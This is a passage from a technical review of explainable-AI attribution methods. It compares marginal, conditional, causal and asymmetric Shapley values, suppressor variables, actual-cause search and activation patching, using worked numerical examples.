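The method draws the missing inputs from this distribution many times, runs the predictor on each completed case and averages the outputs. A second method, the Gaussian copula, lets each input's distribution have its own shape. It converts each input to a normal scale by rank, applies the same formulas, and converts the draws back to the original scale.

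The third method makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. It measures the distance $D_S$ between the case at hand and each training case, using only the inputs in $S$, and gives the training case the weight $\exp(-D_S^2/2\sigma^2)$, so the missing inputs come mostly from similar cases. As $\sigma$ approaches infinity, the weights become equal and the method reduces to the marginal rule. Similar cases become scarce as $S$ grows, so the fourth method uses this weighting only when $S$ has at most three members and uses one of the first two methods for larger sets.

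Aas and colleagues tested these estimates on simulated data, where they could calculate the true conditional scores. With a linear predictor and three normal inputs, the original Kernel SHAP did well when the inputs were independent. Once the correlation exceeded 0.05, all the new estimates were closer to the true scores than Kernel SHAP's were. This shows that the estimates work, but not that conditional scores are the right thing to estimate, because Aas and colleagues used those scores as the truth, just as Janzing and colleagues used marginal scores in their tests.

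Later work has mostly looked for better estimates. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) offers two methods. One learns to generate the missing inputs, and the other trains a model to predict the value function directly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pretrained on many tables, which can make predictions on a new table without further training.

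All these methods use a second model to explain the first, which is a serious practical objection to the conditional rule. If the second model misjudges how the inputs are related, its errors distort the attribution scores for the first. Sarpong and Commey list validating such a model among the field's open problems. According to Gnasso, shapr and xplainfi, two software packages that compute conditional Shapley importances, provide no confidence intervals with established coverage. A user who sees a small score for an input therefore can't easily tell whether the input carries a little information or the estimate is slightly off.

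### Credit for inputs the predictor never reads

The other main objection is that the conditional rule can credit an input that the predictor ignores, as it did with body mass index in the health survey model. Kumar and colleagues call this the *indirect influence* debate. On one side they place Adler and colleagues, who hold that a model can use a column's information without reading that column, if other columns predict it. The classic case is redlining, in which lenders turned down whole neighbourhoods and so excluded people by race. A model without a column for race can do the same through postcodes, and a conditional score for race could reveal it. On the other side, Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit an input that cannot change the output.

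Both sides are right about some uses. An auditor looking for proxies wants to know how much the predictions reveal about race. An applicant who wants a different decision gains nothing from changing a number that the lender's program doesn't use. But Chen and colleagues, who suggested conditional scores for such audits, note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also identify proxies.

Kumar and colleagues consider the choice between the rules a catch-22. The marginal rule depends on what the predictor does with impossible cases, and the conditional rule requires a model of how the inputs are related. The conditional rule also makes the scores depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose a predictor multiplies two independent inputs with mean 0, $f = ab$, and both equal 1 in the case at hand. Each gets a score of 1/2. Now add a column $c$ that is an exact copy of $b$. The score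 for $a$ rises to 2/3, and $b$ and $c$ get 1/6 each, although no prediction has changed. If $b$ is a sensitive characteristic and $c$ a harmless-looking column that always matches it, two fairness audits of the same predictor can produce different scores only because one of them lists $c$, and there is no way to tell from the data which list is right.

### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

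Chen and colleagues argued that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application. Marginal scores are *true to the model* because they credit only inputs that the predictor uses, while conditional scores are *true to the data* because they respect the correlations among the inputs. A lender explaining why it refused a loan needs marginal scores. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments needs conditional scores, since many models may fit the data equally well and the biologist has no special interest in the one that training produced.

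Conditional scores did better than marginal scores in the gene experiment by Chen and colleagues, but the experiment also weakens the case for needing them. The model was a lasso, a linear model that had kept only one gene from each correlated group. Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, which shares the weight among correlated inputs, so the marginal scores spread the credit among them too. Biologists already tend to prefer the elastic net for this kind of work, so choosing a better model may remove some of the need for conditional scores.

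Calling these explanations "true to the data" is also an overstatement, because the conditional value function is an expectation of the predictor's output and does not include the real outcome. If a predictor always returns the average outcome, every input scores zero, however closely that input is related to the outcome.

Readers often cannot tell which kind of score they are looking at. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional rule as standard in the field, while Whitehouse and colleagues, in the same year, describe the marginal rule as dominant. In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey therefore include a ten-item checklist that calls for every paper to name the value function it computes. Without that, they write, a Shapley value is "an underdetermined quantity". Their example report on a credit predictor names the marginal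 rule, identifies the reference data as 1,000 training samples, and warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

This is sensible advice and takes a sentence or two to follow. It would clear up many apparent disagreements between explanations, but an author who follows it can still use the wrong rule for the purpose.

### Inputs that help but say nothing on their own

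Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want a stricter link to the data than the conditional rule provides. They say a method should mark an input as important only if that input is statistically associated with the target, the real outcome the model is trained to predict. They call this the *statistical association property* and argue that people take it for granted whenever they use scores to check a model against expert knowledge or to make discoveries.

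Supporters of this view mainly cite as evidence the *suppressor variable*, an input that improves predictions although it is unrelated to the target. For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading.

A small version of the problem shows what the Shapley rules do. Let the target $y$ and a disturbance $s$ be independent standard normal variables. One instrument records their sum, $x_1 = y + s$, and the other records only the disturbance, $x_2 = s$. The predictor $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $y$ exactly, but $x_2$ alone carries no information about $y$, because $s$ and $y$ are independent.

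If $y = 2$ and $s = 1$, then $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ and the prediction is 2. The average prediction is 0.

| Inputs fixed | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 = 3$ | 3 | 1.5 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The marginal entries come from replacing the missing input with its average, which is 0. For the conditional entry of 1.5, note that $y$ and $s$ contribute equally to the variance of $x_1$, so the best guess is that half of the 3 comes from $y$. Averaging over the two orders gives the marginal scores

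$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(3 - 0) + (2 - (-1))\bigr] = 3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(-1 - 0) + (2 - 3)\bigr] = -1,$$

and the conditional scores

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1.5 - 0) + (2 - 0)\bigr] = 1.75, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(0 - 0) + (2 - 1.5)\bigr] = 0.25.$$

Both pairs add up to 2, as they should. Both rules give $x_2$ a nonzero score, but with opposite signs. Under the conditional rule, $x_2$ gets its credit when it is added second, because it raises the best guess from 1.5 to 2.

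Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived general formulas for a similar two-class problem. LIME, integrated gradients and both kinds of SHAP assigned importance to the suppressor. Its weight in the best linear predictor can be more than twice that of the informative input, so looking only at the top scores doesn't rule it out. Tests that remove an input and check whether predictions get worse don't rule it out either. In the example above, setting $x_2$ to 0 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, which seems to confirm that $x_2$ matters.

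This can mislead people. A doctor who sees age among the top scores may reject a sound model, or start looking for an effect of age on the disease. In a hiring model, a large score for sex may mean the model discriminates, or that it uses sex to remove a distortion from another input. Haufe and colleagues recommend methods such as Pattern, which for a linear model scores each input by its covariance with the output. In the example, Pattern gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

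Haufe and colleagues are right that a score of this kind is not reliable evidence about the target. But a zero for $x_2$ would be just as misleading to an engineer, because the prediction rises from 2 to 3 if the second instrument fails and reads 0 instead of 1. They acknowledge that a developer may want a list of all the inputs a model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose.

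A deeper problem is that their condition tests each input separately. Suppose the target is 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 when they land the same way. Each coin alone is independent of the target, so the condition allows neither to be given any importance, although together they determine the target completely. Haufe and colleagues want to use the condition partly to discover unknown interactions, for instance between genes, and there it could rule out the inputs that matter. Wilming and colleagues limit their analysis to a linear problem and leave interactions to later work. It is also unclear how much harm suppressors do in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls the effect hard to estimate and expects it to vary considerably between fields.

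### Monitoring and choosing what to measure

Questions about association are the right ones when nobody plans to change the inputs, as in monitoring. A bank may wait years to learn whether its borrowers repay, so it needs another sign that its model has stopped working. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) looks for this sign in the distribution of the attributions, and considers conditional scores better suited to models with highly correlated inputs.

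In the suppressor example, suppose a cable comes loose and the second instrument starts to record unrelated noise with the same average and spread as before. The mean squared error of the predictions rises from 0 to 2. The marginal scores are $x_1$ and $-x_2$, and each keeps the same distribution, so monitoring them one at a time doesn't reveal the fault. The conditional score for the second input is $x_1/4 - x_2/2$, and its variance triples from 0.125 to 0.375. Checking the correlation between the instruments would also catch the fault, without using attributions.

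Choosing what to measure is another such case, because measuring something reveals its value without changing it. Here one should be careful about which association to use. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) separates the improvement that an input brings on its own, the improvement it brings when all the others are already known, and the Shapley average over all orders. In the suppressor example, as shares of the variance of $y$ explained, these come to:

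| Input | On its own | Added to the other | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A hospital that can afford only one instrument should buy the first. If it already has the first, adding the second will remove all the remaining error, even though the second would get no credit under Haufe and colleagues' condition. The Shapley average does not measure an instrument's value in either situation.

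The Shapley formula can also credit inputs that are not worth measuring. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$, and only $X_3$ affects the outcome directly. Once $X_3$ is measured, the other two add no information about the outcome. If $X_1$ and the noise added at each step have variance 1, the inputs together explain 3 units of the outcome's variance, and the Shapley formula splits them into 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. Someone using these scores to decide what to measure might pay for all three inputs when $X_3$ alone would be enough.

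## The view that explanations must follow the causes among the inputs

Some inputs determine others. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, trained a network on records from the U.S. Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). One input records whether a household has an elderly member, another whether it has a disabled member, and a third whether it has either. Changing the first from "no" to "yes" while holding the third at "no" produces a record of a household that cannot exist.

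Most dependencies are looser than this. Season affects temperature, but a December day can be as warm as an October one. Even so, changing the season while holding the temperature fixed takes two interventions, one to change the season and another to cancel its effect on temperature. People who ask why a model made a prediction rarely have both changes in mind. Supporters of this view therefore want a change in one input to carry through to the inputs it affects.

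Otherwise, they argue, explanations leave out root causes and show only their effects. Suppose a gene causes a disease only by raising the level of a protein in the blood. If a predictor has both inputs but uses only the protein, the marginal rule gives the gene a score of zero. Heskes and colleagues show the same problem with a predictor of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. It forecast 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, with a temperature of about 13 degrees Celsius on both days. Marginal scores attributed both forecasts almost entirely to temperature, so the two explanations were nearly identical. The explanations may well have been right about which inputs the predictor used. But they left out that 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December, and that the forecast was low for October and high for December, which someone wondering why so many people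 will rent bikes in December would want to know.

### Two ways to put causes into Shapley values

Causal Shapley values use the causal value function and average over all orders as usual. Heskes and colleagues also split each input's contribution in two. Suppose somebody has already set the inputs in $S$ and now sets input $i$ as well, and let $R$ be the remaining inputs. Writing $\mathbb{E}_{do(S)}$ for an average taken after setting the inputs in $S$, the two parts are

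$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \mathbb{E}_{do(S)}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R)] - \mathbb{E}_{do(S)}[f(x_S, X_i, X_R)],\\
\text{indirect} &= \mathbb{E}_{do(S \cup i)}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R)] - \mathbb{E}_{do(S)}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R)].
\end{aligned}$$

The direct part is the change in the model's expected output when the value of input $i$ is inserted and the distribution of the remaining inputs is left unchanged. The indirect part is the further change when those inputs respond to that value. Marginal scores have no indirect part, because the marginal rule keeps the distribution of the remaining inputs fixed.

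An input that the predictor does not use can therefore receive credit, as under the conditional rule, but only if it affects an input that the predictor does use. In the earlier example, two inputs are always equal and the predictor returns the first. When both inputs are 1, the second scores 1/4 if it causes the first, and 0 if the first causes it or something else causes both.

Earlier, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige had put causal knowledge into the orders instead of the value function. They keep the conditional rule but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. Frye and colleagues give up the requirement that inputs contributing equally to every subset get equal scores, because when one input fully determines another, they may want to credit only the cause. A user who knows nothing about the causes weights every order equally, which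 gives the ordinary conditional scores.

They tried this on a network that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight inputs, such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small score under the ordinary conditional rule and the largest of all under the asymmetric one. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, so when it comes first it receives the credit for everything it reveals about them. It received about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy, which is a lot because always guessing the more common class would be right 76% of the time.

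Placing effects before causes in the orders can test for discrimination. In simulated university admissions, Frye and colleagues placed the applicant's choice of department before gender, so that gender got credit only for what it added once the department was known. Gender's score was practically zero when it affected admission only through the choice of department, but not when men also received more recommendations, which the data did not record. An ordinary Shapley score could not separate these cases, because it mixes orders in which gender comes first with orders in which it comes last.

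### Yesterday's value and today's

A series with two values is enough to compare all these scores. Yesterday's value $X_1$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Today's value is

$$X_2 = 0.8\,X_1 + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 0.36. The variance of $X_2$ is then $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. Suppose that both values turn out to be 1. One predictor uses only today's value, $f = 2x_2$, and another uses only yesterday's, $f = 2x_1$. Both predict 2, and both predict 0 on average, so there are 2 units to divide.

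Someone who observes $X_1 = 1$ expects today's value to be 0.8, and someone who observes $X_2 = 1$ expects yesterday's value to have been 0.8, because the two variables have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8. But while intervening to set yesterday's value to 1 raises today's expected value to 0.8, intervening to set today's value to 1 leaves yesterday's expected value at 0.

With $v(\emptyset) = 0$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 2$, averaging over both orders gives

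$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\, v(\{1\}) + \tfrac12\,\bigl[2 - v(\{2\})\bigr], \qquad \phi_2 = 2 - \phi_1.$$

The asymmetric score uses only the order in which yesterday comes first, so $\phi_1 = v(\{1\})$ and $\phi_2 = 2 - v(\{1\})$.

| Predictor | Rule | $v$ with only yesterday fixed | $v$ with only today fixed | Score for yesterday | Score for today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_2$ | Marginal | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
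| $2x_2$ | Conditional | 1.6 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| $2x_2$ | Causal | 1.6 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| $2x_2$ | Asymmetric | 1.6 | not needed | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| $2x_1$ | Marginal | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $2x_1$ | Conditional | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| $2x_1$ | Causal | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $2x_1$ | Asymmetric | 2 | not needed | 2 | 0 |

The marginal scores show which value the predictor used. The conditional scores measure how informative each value is about the forecast, regardless of which came first. Today's value gets a conditional score of 0.8, even though the predictor uses only yesterday's value, because today's value is informative about yesterday's.

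The causal scores measure how the forecast would change if somebody set the values in the series, averaged over the possible orders of setting them. For $2x_2$, they match the conditional scores because the only link between the two days runs from yesterday to today. Yesterday's 0.8 is entirely indirect, and today's 1.2 is entirely direct. For $2x_1$, today's score is zero because setting today's value can't change yesterday's.

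The asymmetric scores distinguish between what could be predicted from yesterday's value and what was new today. Since yesterday's value was 1, today's was expected to be 0.8. The remaining 0.2 of today's value was noise, which the predictor doubles to 0.4. This is often the most natural account for a forecaster who sees values arrive one by one.

However, a causal Shapley value is not the same as a causal effect. Setting yesterday's value to 1 raises the forecast of $2x_2$ by 1.6, but yesterday's value scores only 0.8, because in half the orders today's value is already fixed and changing yesterday's no longer affects the forecast. Setting today's value to 1 raises the forecast by 2. The two effects add up to 3.6, but the scores must add up to 2, so they can't both match the effects.

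Reddy and colleagues make a similar complaint in their 2023 extension of average causal effects, but they keep the effects. To calculate the direct effect of an input, they change it while the inputs it affects keep the values they would have had with it at its baseline. For the indirect effect, they hold the input at its baseline and give the inputs it affects the values they would have had after the change. With a baseline of 0, yesterday's value has a direct effect of 0 on $2x_2$ and an indirect effect of 1.6. But they calculate these effects in a network with trained links between its inputs, and they assume that the inputs have no hidden common causes. Their method doesn't help someone who has to explain an ordinary network already in use.

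### How a cause and its effect share the credit

Asymmetric scores can change abruptly when an analyst adds a causal link that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with a predictor that returns 1 if two yes-or-no inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the inputs are independent, each is "yes" half the time, and they differ in the case being explained. Each gets a score of 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first input causes the second, with a strength of zero, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2. The first input is now always added first, and knowing it alone doesn't change the expected output, so the second gets all the credit for their joint effect. Causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

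The same feature complicates the use of asymmetric scores on time series. Frye and colleagues applied them to a network that detects epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. When the steps were ordered by time, the scores dropped by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. Seizures mostly last 30 to 120 seconds, so a seizure either spanned the whole recording or was absent from it, and no part of the recording was special. The scores show that the later steps added little once the first 25 were known. This doesn't mean that the network relied on the beginning of the recording.

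Heskes and colleagues still consider asymmetric scores useful where there is a clear order in time, partly because people tend to blame the root cause in a chain of events. For the two bike forecasts, the asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to the season, while the causal scores divided it between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation more natural, but they did not ask any users.

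Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, reject both methods. They consider causal Shapley values incoherent because the method considers setting today's value without yesterday's value, which produced it. This objection is weak, because an intervention by definition sets a variable regardless of its usual causes. Their objection to asymmetric scores is stronger. These scores always add a cause before its effect, so the cause gets no share of the credit for what the two achieve only in combination.

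Their own method, DAG-SHAP, scores the arrows in a causal diagram. In the two-day example, the arrows run from yesterday to today, from yesterday to the forecast and from today to the forecast. Setting an arrow sends the observed value along that arrow alone. The method averages over the orders in which the arrows into an input come before the arrows out of it, then adds up the scores of each input's outgoing arrows to get that input's score. For $f = 2x_2$, this gives 1.6 and 0.4, the same as the asymmetric rule.

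The results differ when inputs interact. For the predictor that checks whether two inputs differ, the useless link changes the DAG-SHAP scores from 1/4 each to 1/6 and 1/3, which is a smaller change than the asymmetric rule produces.

In a test on simulated data, Sun and colleagues found a mean absolute error of 6.84 for DAG-SHAP, 19.80 for marginal scores, 58.75 for causal scores and 78.92 for asymmetric ones. They calculated the scores they treated as correct by making a separate copy of a variable for each of its outgoing arrows and adding up the copies' scores. This method assumes that credit belongs to arrows, so the test favours DAG-SHAP. Earlier tests similarly favoured marginal or conditional scores by taking one of them as the truth.

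### Which inputs would have had to be different

A person refused a loan may care less about scores than about what would have changed the decision. Strobel and colleagues answer this with a definition of an *actual cause*, meaning a cause of one particular event, by Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. In its 2015 version, a set of inputs, with the values they had, is an actual cause of a decision if it meets three conditions:

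1. The inputs did have those values, and the decision did occur.
2. Giving the inputs other values would have changed the decision, if necessary with some further inputs held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The further inputs held fixed in the second condition are the *contingency*. All other inputs respond to the change through their structural equations. The contingency is held fixed because changing an input can have a side effect that hides that input's importance.

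In the loan example, a network estimates the risk of default from five yes-or-no inputs: high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. Income affects expenses, both affect cash flow, and cash flow and the guarantor affect unsecured exposure. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network estimates a risk of 0.66, and the bank considers a risk of 0.5 or more high.

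Removing the high expenses lowers the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are an actual cause. Removing the negative cash flow does not bring the risk below 0.5, because for this applicant the change also creates unsecured exposure. If unsecured exposure stays absent, as it actually was, the risk does fall below 0.5, so negative cash flow is a second actual cause, with unsecured exposure as the contingency. Better cash flow oddly creates unsecured exposure here because the invented model includes a noise term that reverses the usual rule for this applicant. The example illustrates the definition well, but it also shows how much the answer depends on the equations.

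Treating the inputs as independent can miss root causes, as it does for a second applicant. When the equations linking the inputs are included, this applicant's low income is an actual cause on its own, because a higher income would also have changed their expenses and cash flow. Without those equations, no single input is a cause, and the search finds only pairs of inputs that are causes together.

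Finding all the actual causes is hard because each of the $n$ inputs can be part of the cause, part of the contingency or free to respond, which gives up to $3^n$ combinations. Strobel and colleagues reduce the work by checking many combinations at once. Their algorithm picks a candidate cause, sets it to its changed value, and leaves the roles of the other inputs undecided. It then calculates the range each input could take and passes these ranges through the structural equations and the layers of the network. This gives an interval that contains the network's output for every possible contingency.

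If the whole interval lies at or above 0.5, no contingency can change the decision, and the algorithm drops the candidate. If the whole interval lies below 0.5, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, the algorithm splits on an undecided input, calculating one interval for the case where that input responds and another for the case where it stays fixed. For the first applicant, changing the guarantor gives an interval from 0.35 to 0.83. Splitting on unsecured exposure gives two intervals that both lie above 0.5, so the lack of a guarantor is not a cause by itself. The algorithm tries small sets first and skips any set that contains a cause already found, which satisfies the third condition.

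On simulated models, the new algorithm found every actual cause within three minutes in all runs with up to 28 inputs. Trying every combination failed with 22 or more inputs. The new algorithm failed in every run with 34 inputs, and it handles only yes-or-no inputs, so it can't be used on a forecaster that takes a hundred past temperatures.

The SNAP study applies this to 20 inputs. Federal regulations define ten of them as logical combinations of the others. The network predicts whether a review would find an error in a household's benefits and flags households for review. The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles. Strobel and colleagues searched each profile for causes twice, once with the links between the inputs and once without.

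The median number of causes per profile was 23 with the links and 50 without them. Of the 1,118 causes found without the links, 14.9% were spurious, meaning that the change no longer reversed the decision once the dependent inputs responded. Another 14.8% exactly matched a cause found with the links. The remaining 70% or so still reversed the decision but changed more inputs than necessary.

This is strong evidence that ignoring dependencies can clutter an explanation, because the links here are mostly a matter of definition. The 14.9% figure is less useful, because it comes from 11 profiles and one network that was right 62.8% of the time, when always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 60.3% of the time. The assumed model also leaves out deductions, state waivers and special kinds of household. The "spurious" changes are spurious only as accounts of a possible household.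 Each would still reverse the decision if somebody typed it into the program, which is all an explanation has to show under the first view in this debate. Using the links also doesn't make every cause practical. The algorithm can name "eligible" as a cause, although a household can become eligible only by changing something else.

### Redrawing part of a heartbeat

Continuous series need a different approach. *Explaining Time Series Classification Predictions via Causal Attributions* (Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2024, revised November 2025) proposes CausalConceptTS, a method that divides a series into segments and estimates how the classifier's output would change if one segment looked as it does in another class. In a heart recording, for example, the segments are the waves of each beat, and the classes are healthy people and patients with a certain kind of heart attack.

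The method removes one segment and has a diffusion model fill the gap. A diffusion model generates data by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. One such model, trained only on patients, redraws the segment as it might look in a patient, given the rest of the recording. Another, trained only on healthy people, redraws it as it might look in a healthy person. The classifier then scores 40 versions of each kind, and the attribution for the segment is

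$$\log_2(\text{average output, patient versions}) - \log_2(\text{average output, healthy versions}).$$

A score of 1 means that the patient versions double the predicted probability. For comparison, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff calculate an associational score, which compares the output for the original recording with the average output when a model trained on both classes redraws the segment. This score is close to the conditional rule when every segment except one is known.

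They compared the two on three classifiers, which predicted drought from six months of weather, detected heart attacks and detected schizophrenia from brain activity. The maps of scores often had much in common, but some signs differed:

| Task | Input | Causal score | Associational score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | Precipitation | Positive, the largest effect | Negative |
| Heart attack | T wave, lead III | Positive | Negative |
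| Heart attack | P wave, lead III | Positive | Negative |

The P wave and the T wave are the small waves before and after the main spike of a heartbeat. A lead is one of the electrical views of the heart. Both methods gave positive scores to the main spike in leads II, III and aVF, where this kind of heart attack causes known changes.

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff cite the causal scores' better agreement with the medical and meteorological literature as evidence in favour of those scores. This evidence is weak because the literature is about hearts and droughts, while the scores are meant to describe a classifier. If the classifier has learned something false, correct scores should disagree with the experts. Agreement with the schizophrenia literature is also easy to achieve, since published studies have linked each of the four brain states in the test to the illness. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff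 themselves mention the reliance on experts as a limitation and call for artificial data with a known causal structure.

The signs may also differ for a simpler reason, which is that the two methods use different baselines. This can change a sign even if neither method makes a mistake. The causal score compares a typical patient's segment with a typical healthy one, so a good classifier will usually make it positive. The associational score compares this patient's segment with the average over both classes. In their toy example, the series is a wave with an amplitude between 0 and 2, the positive class has amplitudes above 1, and the predicted probability is half the amplitude. If more than about 72% of the data belong to the positive class, a member of that class with an amplitude just over 1 gets a negative associational score. They call this unnatural, but it correctly reflects that the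 wave is weaker than average.

CausalConceptTS also follows the causes only partly. It models how the class affects a segment, but not how a changed segment affects later ones. It therefore produces a patient's recording with one healthy wave in it, a combination that may never occur. It also keeps the length of each segment fixed, although some heart conditions show mainly in the width of a wave. It does not adjust for confounders such as the patient's age.

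### When the causal diagram is wrong

All these methods require someone to specify what causes what, which nobody knows for most datasets. Frye and colleagues concede that incorrect causal knowledge would cancel the benefits of their method. In the two-day example, suppose the values are correlated only because a hidden common cause, such as the weather, drives both. Setting yesterday's value then has no effect on today's, so the correct causal scores for $f = 2x_2$ are 0 and 2. An analyst who assumes that yesterday's value affects today's will report 0.8 and 1.2. The data are the same under either causal structure, so the analyst cannot detect the mistake from them.

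One answer is to learn the diagram from data, as *Causal SHAP* (2025) does. But data often don't determine the direction of an arrow. In the two-day example, $X_1 = 0.8\,X_2 + \text{noise}$ fits exactly as well as the true equation. We know the direction only because yesterday came first, and knowing the order in time does not rule out a common cause. *Causal SHAP* also weights each input by its estimated causal effect on the real outcome, so an input with no causal path to that outcome scores zero. In the ice cream example, sales would get no credit, although changing the sales figure changes the forecast of drownings by 0.5. The zero score would hide a fault that someone checking the predictor would want to find.

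A more convincing reply is that the methods can work with partial knowledge. For the bike forecasts, Heskes and colleagues specified only that the long-term trend comes before the season and the season before the weather, without having to say how temperature, humidity and wind affect one another. For each group of inputs on the same level, the user also states whether the correlations within it come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) requires the same information. Most people could confidently order season and weather, but the source of the correlations is often much harder to determine.

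Heskes and colleagues also point out that the other rules correspond to diagrams. When all inputs are on one level, causal Shapley values equal marginal ones if hidden common causes explain every correlation, and conditional ones if mutual influence does. On this argument, an analyst who avoids drawing a diagram has still chosen one, and probably a worse one. This is a good argument against using marginal scores to predict what would happen if the real season or sales changed, but Janzing and colleagues could answer that their scores aren't meant to describe the world.

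Rozenfeld's result that the conditional rule averages over both causal directions also allows a more charitable reading of the rule. For $2x_2$, the asymmetric scores are 1.6 and 0.4 in one direction and 0 and 2 in the other, which average to 0.8 and 1.2. Weighting both directions equally is reasonable when the order of the two inputs is unknown, but a poor choice when the order is obvious, as it is for two days.

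Published tests give little evidence of how much damage a wrong diagram does in practice, because they usually supply the right one. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), for example, compares attribution scores with known effects on randomly generated diagrams, and it computes causal Shapley values by sampling from the true structural model. An analyst with real data can at least repeat the calculation under each diagram that seems plausible. If a hidden cause accounted for 0.3 of the 0.8 that links the two days, yesterday's causal score for $2x_2$ would be 0.5. If it accounted for all 0.8, the score would be 0. When the analyst can't rule out a shared cause, reporting the range from 0 to 0.8 is more honest than reporting a single number.

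## The view that the network's internal mechanism must be tested

The causal diagram of a neural network is known, because the code specifies every unit, connection and weight. Anyone who runs the network can read an intermediate value, overwrite it and see how the output changes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treated the network as a causal model, but they eliminated the hidden layers to get a function of the inputs alone. Others keep those layers because they want to know how the network gets from its inputs to its output.

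Two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. One might add 27 and 64 by carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens, and another might look the sum up in a memorised table. If they agree on every pair of numbers, a method that uses only inputs and outputs must give both the same explanation. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of CXPlain, which cannot link an input's effect to anything inside the predictor.

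Someone who only wants to know how much an input affects a prediction can change the input and rerun the network. But people often also make claims about how the network works, such as that it "carries the one" when it adds or "recognises sentiment". These claims matter in practice because nobody can try every input. A network that carries should also correctly add pairs of numbers it has never seen, while one that has memorised a table of sums may not.

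### Swapping a value inside the network

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use two-digit addition to explain the basic experiment. Suppose a researcher thinks that one component of a network records whether the ones digits add up to more than 9. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a source problem, 18 + 11, which needs no carry, and save the component's activation (its numerical value).
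2. Run the network on a base problem, 27 + 64, which does need a carry.
3. During this second run, overwrite the component with the saved activation and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Read the answer. If the component holds the carry and the later layers use it, the answer will be 81 instead of 91.

Researchers call this *activation patching*, and it is an intervention in Pearl's sense. A *probe*, by contrast, is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a probe that reads a text's sentiment from a network's twelfth layer with 92% accuracy. The layer therefore contains information about sentiment, but the later layers may never use it.

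Patching can also measure how much of an input's effect passes through a component, which is called *causal mediation analysis*. Suppose changing "awful" to "wonderful" in a film review raises the network's sentiment score from 0 to 1. To find the effect through one hidden unit, researchers keep "awful" in the review, give the unit the value it would have with "wonderful", and measure how much the score rises. Reddy and colleagues calculate indirect effects in the same way, but their mediators are other inputs instead of hidden units.

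The result can depend on the direction of the test. Suppose two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are both 1 for "wonderful" and 0 for "awful", and the score is $\max(h_1, h_2)$. With "awful" in the review, setting either unit to 1 raises the score to 1, so each unit seems to account for the whole effect. With "wonderful" in the review, setting either unit to 0 changes nothing, because the other unit keeps the score at 1. Each unit is sufficient for a high score, but neither is necessary. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse testing in both directions.

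Ahmad and colleagues applied interventions of this kind to image classifiers, changing weights instead of activations. They started with the output for the digit 3 in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They cut the connection from each unit in the last hidden layer to that output and measured the change over many images. If the output fell by a statistically significant amount, they kept the unit as necessary, and if it rose, they classed the unit as a distraction. They then moved back one layer, cut each unit's connections to the units they had kept, and continued towards the input. This gives a causal graph for each class. When a larger network misclassified a white wolf as a malamute, they used the graph to trace the error to features of the animal's head and body.

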